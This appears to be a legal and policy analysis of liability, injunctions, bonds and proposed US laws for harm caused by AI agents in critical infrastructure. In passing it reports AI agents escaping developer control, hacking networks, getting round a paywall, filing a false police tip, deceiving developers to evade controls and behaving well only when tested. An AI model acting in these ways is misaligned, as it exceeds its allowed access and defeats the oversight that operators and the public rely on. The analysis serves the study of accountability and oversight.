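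California's SB 833, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required a person to monitor AI systems in critical infrastructure in real time and, with some exceptions, approve their actions in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted McNerney's argument that California had no standard approach to human oversight, so safety practices varied between sectors. But the bill applied only to state agencies, as the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) shows, so it would have covered the state's own aqueducts but not a privately owned utility like the one in the blackout. Legislators had also cut a duty to report adverse events, as the amended title in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2025) shows.

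The privacy committee approved the bill 15–0, but it never became law. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) lists it as held in committee on 13 August 2026. A second McNerney bill, SB 1011, would have required human oversight when electricity and gas utilities used AI, with people involved in high-risk decisions (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). It was moved to the inactive file in May at McNerney's request (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

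A rule requiring human approval of every command would be hard to carry out. If an agent issues 1,000 commands a minute and a controller needs five seconds to check each one, the utility needs more than 80 controllers working nonstop. Most of them would soon be approving commands out of habit. The requirement would work better if the legislature limited it to the few commands that could do lasting damage.

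Federal agencies have so far relied on advice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and breakers. The agencies advise operators to test a system before connecting it, to keep people involved in important decisions and to be able to run the plant without AI. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. No utility has to follow this advice, but after the blackout the families could use it to show what a careful utility would have done. The EU's AI Act will require similar precautions for high-risk systems in infrastructure, but only from December 2027.

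### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. They have 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours.

Suppose a developer learns, ten days before the blackout, that its model has escaped control at another utility and injured someone, but sees no imminent danger to anyone else. Officials would know about the problem a week before the blackout under a 72-hour reporting limit, but might not learn of it until five days afterwards under a 15-day limit. Utilities already face a shorter deadline than either law sets. One that suddenly loses 300 megawatts of demand for 15 minutes must tell the federal Department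 of Energy within an hour.

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably not have triggered California's duty to report. SB 53 covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So the law would probably not have made OpenAI tell Australia about the Medicare breach any sooner than it did, which was after a month. The blackout would count if the agent was out of control, but if the agent had only misread a sensor, the developer could argue that it had no duty to report.

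A developer that breaks the reporting rules can owe up to $1 million under California's SB 53, or up to $1 million for a first violation in New York, even if the violation harmed nobody. A victim can also use the violation as evidence of negligence, but still has to show that it contributed to the harm. This may be difficult in California, where the reports go to the state's emergency office and are exempt from the public records law. The victim would have to prove that officials would have passed the warning on and that the operator would have acted on it. Requiring developers to warn every operator that uses the model, as carmakers notify owners of a recall, would make causation much easier to prove.

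### When can a judge order a company to stop?

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can issue one before any harm occurs, but the claimant must show that harm is coming. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that to get an order before trial, a claimant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The judge also considers who would probably win at trial, how much the order would hurt each side, and the public interest. California's state courts weigh the chance of winning against the harm to each side, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker one on the other.

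Courts disagree on whether a very large but improbable harm can justify an order to prevent it. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a company to close a chemical waste site above an old coal mine and remove the waste, although nobody had yet been hurt. The court relied on expert evidence that the ground would probably sink and let chemicals escape. One judge wrote separately that a claimant should be able to show a lower probability of harm if the possible harm is severe.

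Claimants who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had no such success. They feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, but in 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear did not give them standing, the right to bring the case. The ruling would help AI developers less than it appears to, because the physicists behind the accelerator had published reports saying it was safe, while several AI companies' leaders have said that their technology could cause a catastrophe.

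But severity alone can't justify every order. In the earlier grid example, a $1 trillion disaster had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, for an expected cost of $100 million a year. An order to isolate safety tests would be worthwhile if it cost $20 million a year and halved the risk. A freeze on development that eliminated the risk but cost the public $10 billion a year in lost benefits would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of disaster were at least 1 in 100.

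### The lawsuit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, they want an immediate injunction barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. They also want to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

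The groups' only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which suits a case about future harm because it lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five such practices the groups name, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. A private claimant suing directly for public nuisance would normally have to show a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. The unfair competition claim is a way to raise the same argument under a different test.

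That test still requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue Aetna after staff had spent time responding to one of the insurer's policies. The spending must serve the group's existing mission and can't be for preparing the lawsuit. Public Citizen, which has campaigned on consumer safety for decades, should find the mission requirement easier to meet than a group that formed to campaign on AI. The groups would find it harder to sue in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot gain standing just by spending money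 to oppose something.

The groups combine recent incidents with the companies' own warnings to show that harm is probable and close. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the break-in at Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. The warnings include an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's filing for investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The statement about insurance supports the claim that money could not repair the harm.

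The incidents did limited damage, while the warnings concern catastrophes that have not happened. An executive's estimate for the future of AI as a whole is weak evidence about the next model. The groups' best answer is that a court should ask when it will lose the chance to act, rather than when the harm will arrive, because an order against training a model comes too late if the company has already trained it and can't control it.

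*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups also cite California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming the AI, as a reason to hold developers responsible for what their agents do. This reads too much into the statute, which only removes a defence.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but the case for the court order the nonprofits seek much harder to make. Nobody can predict exactly how AI models, aircraft or medicines will perform, but the law permits aircraft and medicines because people can test, limit and monitor the risks. The comparison is fair, although regulators approve aircraft and medicines before the public uses them, and no American regulator does that for AI models.

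A judge would also have to enforce the order. In 2025 a federal court refused to issue a pretrial order stopping Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, and part of their argument about lost licensing income was speculative. Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, explains that the court also worried about managing an order covering a growing and undefined set of songs. "More capable than the current model" is no easier to define. A new model might write better software but read images worse, and the judge would have to decide whether the company could release it.

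Another obstacle is that a private claimant who wins an injunction before trial in California must normally post security to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong. A freeze might cost five of the world's richest companies billions of dollars, and four nonprofits could not guarantee even a small part of that.

According to Bot Mutiny, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response by 13 November. No reports of either have appeared since. Meta declined to comment. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August that AI would bring people more prosperity, health and freedom, as earlier technologies had. The companies will probably argue something similar when the court considers what the public would lose from a freeze.

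### Requests from state governments

State officials avoid some of these obstacles. They don't have to show they lost money, and California does not require public bodies to post security for an injunction. California's attorney general can enforce the Unfair Competition Law directly, as the California Attorney General's *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al* sets out. The Florida Attorney General has similar authority to sue in the public interest.

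In September 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. He argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request was still pending in mid-November (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that policy should apply to the whole industry. It ended the pause on 1 October. A voluntary pause makes the danger look less immediate, but courts know that the defendant can start again.

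In October eight more states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They asked for an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. As with the nonprofits' request, a judge would have no accepted test for whether OpenAI had complied. Florida's request is easier to enforce, since a court can check whether an outside body is overseeing the work. California, in its own lawsuit, asks for changes to how OpenAI tests its models. That should be easier still to enforce, because an engineer can inspect a test environment for an internet connection.

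### Bonds posted before deployment

A bond is money that a company sets aside, or has a financial firm guarantee, before starting something risky. The company gets the money back if nothing goes wrong. An American coal company must post a bond before it opens a surface mine, and regulators release the bond in stages as the company restores the land.

For AI, a bond would make the most difference for companies with few assets. Suppose the integrator in the blackout, which has $5 million, could cut the yearly chance of a blackout from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with a precaution that costs $200,000 a year.

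- Without a bond, the precaution saves the integrator 0.5 per cent of $5 million, or $25,000 a year, so it declines.
- If its investors have put up another $45 million and a regulator holds the full $50 million, the precaution saves 0.5 per cent of $50 million, or $250,000 a year, so it accepts.

A bond creates no moral hazard because the integrator, unlike an insured company, would be risking its investors' own money. But the integrator couldn't use that money for anything else. If the $50 million earned 3 per cent in the regulator's account and investors wanted 10 per cent, the bond would cost $3.5 million a year. That could drive small firms out of infrastructure and leave the market to a few large ones.

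A bond may also be far too small. The minimum bond for an oil or gas lease on US federal land stayed at $10,000 from 1960 until 2024, when plugging a single abandoned well could cost several times as much. No bond would cover the $500 billion disaster from the earlier example. Bonds would therefore be most useful for losses of a predictable size, such as the cost of inspecting networks and restoring service after an agent fails.

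### Paying for a precaution that proves unnecessary

Since 1988, the American nuclear liability scheme, known as Price-Anderson, has covered precautionary evacuations, in which people leave their homes because of an imminent radiation danger, even if the plant then releases no radioactive material. An official with the legal power to order an evacuation must have reasonably decided that it was necessary. The plant's insurance can then cover valid claims from residents and the reasonable extra costs of state and local governments.

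Ordinary tort law gives little help with the costs of a precautionary shutdown, as motorists discovered when they sued over Colonial Pipeline's. Tort law can also make an operator too slow to shut down. Suppose a water utility finds an unknown AI agent in its network, and stopping the pumps to inspect them would cost $3 million. If the pumps keep running, the agent has a 2 per cent chance of doing $500 million of damage, of which $60 million would fall on the utility itself. Stopping the pumps therefore prevents $10 million of expected harm, but only $1.2 million of that is the utility's own. If the utility could not be sued for the rest, it would save money on average by leaving the pumps running.

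Under a similar rule for AI, the developer or deployer responsible for the agent would pay the $3 million. The utility could then be cautious without bearing that cost, and the companies that run agents would have a reason to contain them even when no damage follows. This would partly fill the gap in Weil's proposal, under which the developer pays nothing for a blocked command unless someone has a loss to claim for.

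An official's approval matters because an operator that never pays for a shutdown might order too many. If the chance of damage were 0.1 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the shutdown would prevent only $0.5 million of expected harm at a cost of $3 million, and the official should refuse to approve it. But a grid can fail in seconds, too quickly for an operator to get approval beforehand. A legislature could let operators shut down first and seek approval within a day, as long as they kept the records on which they based the decision.

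### The case against acting early

A test for a rare danger tends to produce many false alarms. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real. A law that banned every flagged model would mostly ban safe ones. If the law instead banned only models that were also flagged by a second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, it would ban about 8 dangerous models and 10 safe ones. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent, since a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave well in both.

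Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Suppose the grid agent causes $10 million of expected harm a year, while the human controllers it would replace cause $30 million. Each year of delay then costs the public an expected $20 million, and the people who suffer from the extra outages will not know that a regulation was partly to blame. A court would overlook this harm if it heard only about what the agent might do.

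Supporters of lighter regulation also worry about competition with China and about conflicting state laws. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 state ones. Competition is a stronger argument against a freeze than against an interlock. An injunction in San Francisco would bind five American companies and none of their Chinese competitors, whereas interlocks required on American grids would apply to any agent connected to them, whoever made it.

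The most serious objection is that nobody has good figures for how often AI agents would cause an infrastructure disaster. This is a good reason to be wary of expensive measures that depend on a particular estimate, but not to reject incident reports, which cost little and would improve the estimates, or a manual fallback, which is also useful after a storm or an ordinary software bug. Legislators can limit the consequences of a wrong estimate by giving stricter measures an expiry date and renewing them only if the incident reports collected by then support doing so.

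## How do the American bills answer the three questions?

No federal statute yet determines who pays when an AI agent causes harm, as the law firm Dickinson Wright noted in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Members of Congress, an Illinois senator and a campaign group have proposed rules since September 2025. The proposals differ on who should pay and when, and one of the bills would reduce developers' liability.

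The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has drafted two model bills that any state legislature can adopt: the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, and its companion, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. In Illinois, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). In Congress, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has sponsored two bills, each with a Democratic partner, and three members of the House of Representatives have published a draft of a third federal bill.

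| Proposal | Who is liable | What triggers liability | How much | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developers of the most capable models | A catastrophe, however careful the developer was | The catastrophic harm, plus civil penalties | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm | A defective model | Whatever state product liability law allows | Model bill for states |
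| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers, but only if they were reckless, acted on purpose or failed to publish safety documents | A catastrophe | Nothing, if the immunity applies | Introduced February 2026, not law |
| AI LEAD Act | Mainly developers | Careless design, a missing warning, a broken warranty or a defect | Damages in a federal claim | Introduced September 2025, not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and deployers | Hacking by an agent | Damages and criminal penalties | Announced October 2026, not law |
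| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Unintended actions against third parties | Damages, with separate penalties for breaking safety rules | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The ARCH Act would declare developing, training and releasing the most capable models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Judges would no longer have to decide that themselves, and victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute argues in its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that the danger remains even with safeguards in place, and that victims can't prove what went wrong when only the developer has access to the evidence.

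The rule applies only to a catastrophe, which the ARCH Act defines as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or "significant disruption of critical infrastructure". The blackout, with 12 deaths and $60 million of ruined equipment, is far below the thresholds for deaths and property damage, but it should still qualify as a disruption of infrastructure. The bill uses the 2001 federal definition of critical infrastructure and adds anything whose loss would debilitate the state. Few states could lose 10 gigawatts for a day without serious damage.

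Smaller failures would be harder to classify, because the bill doesn't define "significant". The water utility whose pumps the bank's agent ruined might qualify if a large city lost its water, but probably not if the pumps served one small town. If the same model caused a warehouse fire that killed 12 people, their families would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

The bill also covers models a developer has never sold. A developer would therefore be liable if its agent escaped an internal test and shut down a grid, whereas it might not be under product liability law. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by a model someone else derived from those weights.

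### Would a single-purpose grid controller be exempt?

The ARCH Act excludes models that are both designed and deployed only for "a single, well-defined task" in a restricted setting. The agent in the blackout has one job, but the developer designed its model for many, so the developer probably could not use the exclusion.

A controller that a company trained from scratch to balance a grid would be exempt, even if it caused an identical blackout. The bill probably would not cover such a controller anyway. It applies only to models that can handle at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and planning, and whose developers have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each state could change that threshold.

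The exclusion mistakenly refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines, while the liability applies to a "frontier AI model". A claimant could therefore argue that the exclusion has no effect. A judge would probably disagree, since the Future of Life Institute's summary lists narrow, single-task tools among the bill's exclusions.

The exclusion gives developers a reason to build narrower models for control rooms. This is mostly good, because a model that can only balance a grid has little ability to do anything else. But a narrow model can still misread a sensor, and the families would then have to prove negligence or a defect.

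### Does lost business count as harm?

The ARCH Act makes a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" but does not list the losses the developer must pay for. Whether they include lost business matters more to the developer than the exact number of deaths, because lost business accounts for $2.4 billion of the loss in the blackout.

The owners of the closed shops would argue that the disruption is itself the harm, since that part of the definition does not mention injury or property. They could add that one purpose of the bill is to make the companies that create the risk bear its cost. The developer would reply that the bill relies on the common law of abnormally dangerous activities, which deals with physical harm, and that a legislature would not abolish the rule against claims for lost business without mentioning it. A cautious judge would probably agree with the developer. If the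 deaths and equipment are worth $200 million, the developer would owe $200 million on its own reading and $2.6 billion on the shop owners' reading. A legislature that adopted the bill could settle the question in one sentence, as Congress did for fishermen after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

Even without that sentence, a state attorney general could make the developer pay more. The bill limits civil penalties to $5 million per violation, but removes the limit when the catastrophe is a disruption of critical infrastructure. A court could therefore set a penalty that reflected the lost business, subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines, but the money would go to the state rather than to the shops.

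### What exempting deployers does to the operator

Only developers can be liable under the ARCH Act. Integrators, cloud hosts, deployers and users are exempt unless they belong to the same corporate group as the developer. In the earlier grid example, placing all liability on the developer cost $2.5 million a year more than the best arrangement, because the operator had no reason to install an interlock.

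The ARCH Act would not go quite that far, because it leaves other law in place, so the families could still sue the utility for negligence. But they would have little reason to, because they would not need to prove negligence in a suit against the developer, while in many states the utility's tariff would protect it from claims of ordinary negligence.

The developer would find it hard to recover any of the money from the utility. The bill lets a developer seek contributions from other developers but does not mention customers, and it voids any promise by a customer to cover the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute wants to stop large developers from pushing liability onto small firms, which was also Arnold's concern. But voiding these promises would also protect a large utility that had refused to spend $0.5 million on an interlock.

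A developer could still refuse to supply any utility that lacks an interlock. If it hosts the model and learns that a customer has removed the device, it can cut that customer off. It has much less control over a utility that runs the model on its own machines. The bill would work better if it let developers recover from an operator that had ignored a reasonable safety condition.

### Treating the model as a product

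The Institute's companion bill leaves operators more exposed to liability. It classifies the most capable models as products, even if customers only use them over the internet, and treats the developer as the manufacturer. If a court finds that a model was defective, any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct helped cause the harm is jointly and severally liable. A utility that skipped the interlock could therefore share liability for the blackout. It might argue that its tariff limits what it owes. The bill voids contract terms that limit claims, but a court might treat a tariff approved by a regulator as more than a contract.

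A developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify as such an alteration. The integrator's tool for overriding limits probably would not qualify either, if the developer's documentation allowed such tools.

The Frontier AI Product Liability Act also lists factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a model is defective. One is whether a person could understand, direct and stop the model under realistic conditions. If the utility's controller had only two seconds to review the fatal command, the approval button would be weak evidence of human control. Another is how the developer tested the model, including whether the testers were independent. Developers must keep the relevant records for at least six years, and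 if they can't produce them, the court may assume that they would have hurt the developer's case.

The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would help the families of people killed in the warehouse fire as well as those killed in the blackout. The families would still have to prove a defect. The shops would gain very little, because state product liability law would still determine which losses can be compensated.

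In Congress, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed something similar in the AI LEAD Act. It would create a federal claim, so victims would no longer depend on whether their state treats software as a product. The design provision, as reproduced on congress.wiki, requires a claimant to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible. The families would find both difficult to prove, but they could ask the court to infer a defect from the accident if such defects ordinarily cause that kind of harm. The bill also allows claims for failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability.

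Deployers would be liable if they intentionally misused a system or substantially changed it without the developer's permission. The utility did neither. If the families sued it anyway, it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case, provided that the developer was solvent and within the court's reach and the utility was not independently liable. That protects customers who bought a faulty product in good faith. But choosing which switches an agent may operate is neither misuse nor alteration, so the bill would give a utility little reason to choose carefully.

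The bill would help the integrator more. It would bar developers from unreasonably restricting their liability in user agreements, so a court might strike down the clause that let the integrator recover only $3 million. According to the table of contents in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also require foreign AI providers to register an agent, which would give victims someone in the United States to serve with a lawsuit.

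In the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Hawley and Durbin say the bill would encourage companies to design systems safely instead of rushing them to market. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, and Mondaq warns that this may be unfair to defendants. Covering earlier harm also does nothing for deterrence, since a developer can't go back and take more care.

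Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, included similar provisions in a nearly 300-page draft she released in March 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft counts financial harm alongside injury and property damage, which would give the closed shops a much better argument than under the ARCH Act. The draft would also make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to the harm. In October Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The change would matter most to people like the pedestrian at the dark junction, who had no contract with anyone in the chain.

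### Immunity for developers that publish

Illinois's SB 3444 would protect a developer from liability for a catastrophe if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and followed the protocol before release. OpenAI supported the bill, which has not become law.

The best argument for it is certainty, because developers would know in advance what they had to do. They would also have a strong reason to publish information that outsiders could check. They could qualify by following the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate their models, so they would not need a separate procedure for Illinois.

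But SB 3444 requires very little in return. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and safeguards, and the developer may remove trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard that the tests or safeguards must meet. A developer would not need to publish either document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee that the model's abilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

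The immunity covers only a "critical harm", which means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". On the facts given, the blackout falls below both thresholds, so the immunity would not apply and the families could sue under existing law. To qualify, the developer might argue for a broad definition of harm that includes the $2.4 billion of lost business, although under the ARCH Act it would argue for a narrow one. The broad definition would probably fail, because courts do not usually treat a shop's expected sales as its property.

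Under these thresholds, a developer could owe less for causing more damage. If its model did $990 million of property damage, it could owe all of it, but with another $10 million of damage it might owe nothing. In the earlier example of a $500 billion disaster, taking the $150 million precaution would save the developer $50 million a year under ordinary liability, which was already too little to justify it. With immunity the saving would be zero, unless a court was likely to consider skipping the precaution reckless.

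Immunity also depends on the cause of the disaster. Unless a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon was involved, the model must have done something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose a larger blackout killed 150 people. If the agent had deceived the staff and deliberately cut off the power, the developer could claim immunity, because a person who did the same would have committed a crime. If the agent had misread a faulty sensor that would have fooled any careful engineer, there would be no crime and no immunity, so the developer would be more exposed to liability for this failure than for the more alarming one.

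The bill protects only developers, so the integrator and the utility would remain liable. In the grid example, holding only the operator liable produced better results than holding only the developer liable, because the interlock was cheap and effective. But in a state where tariffs protect the utility from most claims, the victims of the larger blackout might have nobody to sue except an integrator with $5 million.

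### Agents that break in

Hawley's other bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, deals with unauthorised access. Existing hacking law generally requires intent, so it is poorly suited to AI agents. As MeriTalk describes the bill, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Knowledge should be easy to prove, since developers test their models' ability to hack and often publish the results. The dispute in court would be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, much as in a negligence case, but the developer could also face criminal penalties.

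Deployers would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. An agent can't be reckless in law, so a court would have to look for recklessness in the people who used it. Hawley also explained the plan this way, saying that users would be liable if they deployed an agent "in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The bank in the water utility case was probably careless, but recklessness is harder to prove. The water utility might have a stronger claim against the developer if the model had hacking skills and no safeguard to stop it from leaving the bank's network.

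The bill would not help the families much in the blackout, because the utility gave the agent access and there was no hacking unless the agent also entered parts of the network closed to it. Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that an agent's makers should be responsible if they designed it recklessly and it crashed a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). His hacking bill would cover the hospital if the agent had broken in, but not if the hospital had installed it.

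Unlike most of the proposals, this one could apply before any damage occurs. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to block developers and deployers that attempt or complete a hacking offence. Murphy also emphasises that company leaders could go to prison, which may be a stronger deterrent than damages for a company that can easily pay any fine. Executives might avoid testing what their agents can do in order to claim ignorance, but the words "had reason to know" should make that a weak excuse.

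A court may fill this gap before Congress does. According to Dickinson Wright, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, arguing that the company can't avoid responsibility by blaming an AI. If that claim succeeds, the case for a new federal offence will be weaker, at least for victims in California.

The SAFE AI Act has a broader liability clause. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, and the full draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the clause as making developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Such a rule would suit the water utility well, because the utility had no connection with the agent and nobody intended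 the probes to reach it. Claimants would also not have to prove whether an agent malfunctioned or was misaligned, since the action is unintended either way.

The blackout is less straightforward. The families are third parties, but the developer could argue that the agent acted on the grid and not "against" anyone. The utility bought the agent, so it might not be a third party and would then have to seek the $60 million under its contract.

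The clause is one part of a much larger scheme. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the scheme's biggest problem. Combining liability with testing and emergency orders suits infrastructure better than liability alone, because officials could act on a failed test before anyone lost power.

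### Would strict liability keep useful AI off the grid?

Opponents of strict liability worry that it would deter companies from offering AI that makes people safer. The concern is reasonable, particularly if the developer has to pay for lost business.

Suppose a utility's human controllers have a 0.3 per cent chance each year of causing a blackout like the one in the example, and an agent would reduce this to 0.1 per cent. Because the blackout would cause a total loss of $2.6 billion, the agent would save the public an expected $5.2 million a year. Under the broad reading of the ARCH Act, the agent's developer would expect to owe $2.6 million a year and would have to add that to the agent's price. The utility would save only $120,000 a year in damaged equipment, because its tariff already protects it from most claims over blackouts that its staff cause. Unless the agent also cut the utility's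 running costs by about $2.5 million a year, the utility would keep the human controllers, and the public would face three times the risk of a blackout that it would with the agent.

On the narrow reading, the developer would expect to owe just $200,000 a year, which nearly eliminates the problem but also removes most of the pressure to prevent the outage. The distortion arises because machines are subject to a stricter rule than the people they replace, so another solution is to make the utility pay for blackouts caused by its staff as well as its software. The utility would then save $5.2 million by using the agent and would be willing to pay the higher price.

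Republicans at the September hearing were more concerned about China. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed that the United States must stay competitive. The ARCH Act would apply to any model made available in the state or that caused a catastrophe there, so a Chinese developer would be liable too, though collecting damages from it could be difficult. An American developer would have to include the risk of liability in its price, while a utility could download a Chinese open-weight model without paying its developer for that risk. The AI LEAD Act's registration rule would reduce this price advantage only for companies that complied.

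It is also uncertain whether liability would make developers more careful. Trout blames carelessness at the largest companies mainly on competition and overconfidence, which a new liability rule may not change. Neither of the Institute's bills requires insurance, so under the ARCH Act a developer with $50 billion in assets would still be unwilling to take the $150 million precaution against a $500 billion disaster.

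This objection is much weaker for a blackout that costs between $200 million and $2.6 billion, because a large developer can pay. The ARCH Act may therefore give developers a stronger incentive to prevent regional infrastructure failures than to prevent the worst catastrophes it describes. Hawley himself made a modest claim for liability at the hearing, predicting that companies facing it would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models.

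Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at the same hearing that the common law was flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to AI, and that state tort law could already make companies answer for their agents. He nevertheless encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. These positions are compatible because judges can adapt negligence to AI agents but rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, whereas a legislature can do so at once.

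### What could become law

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. In September the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with him that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, replied that the companies could stop being morally bound, as Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

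Hawley is unusual among Republicans in wanting hard rules, and he opposes some of the industry's proposals. He rejects any antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together, such as the one in Friedman's plan for sharing the cost of disasters.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They would still need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain. The AI LEAD Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act will lapse if they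 don't pass before the current Congress ends, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

States could act without waiting for Congress, and Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law. The break-in at Hugging Face came later and may have made legislators more willing to consider the ARCH Act.

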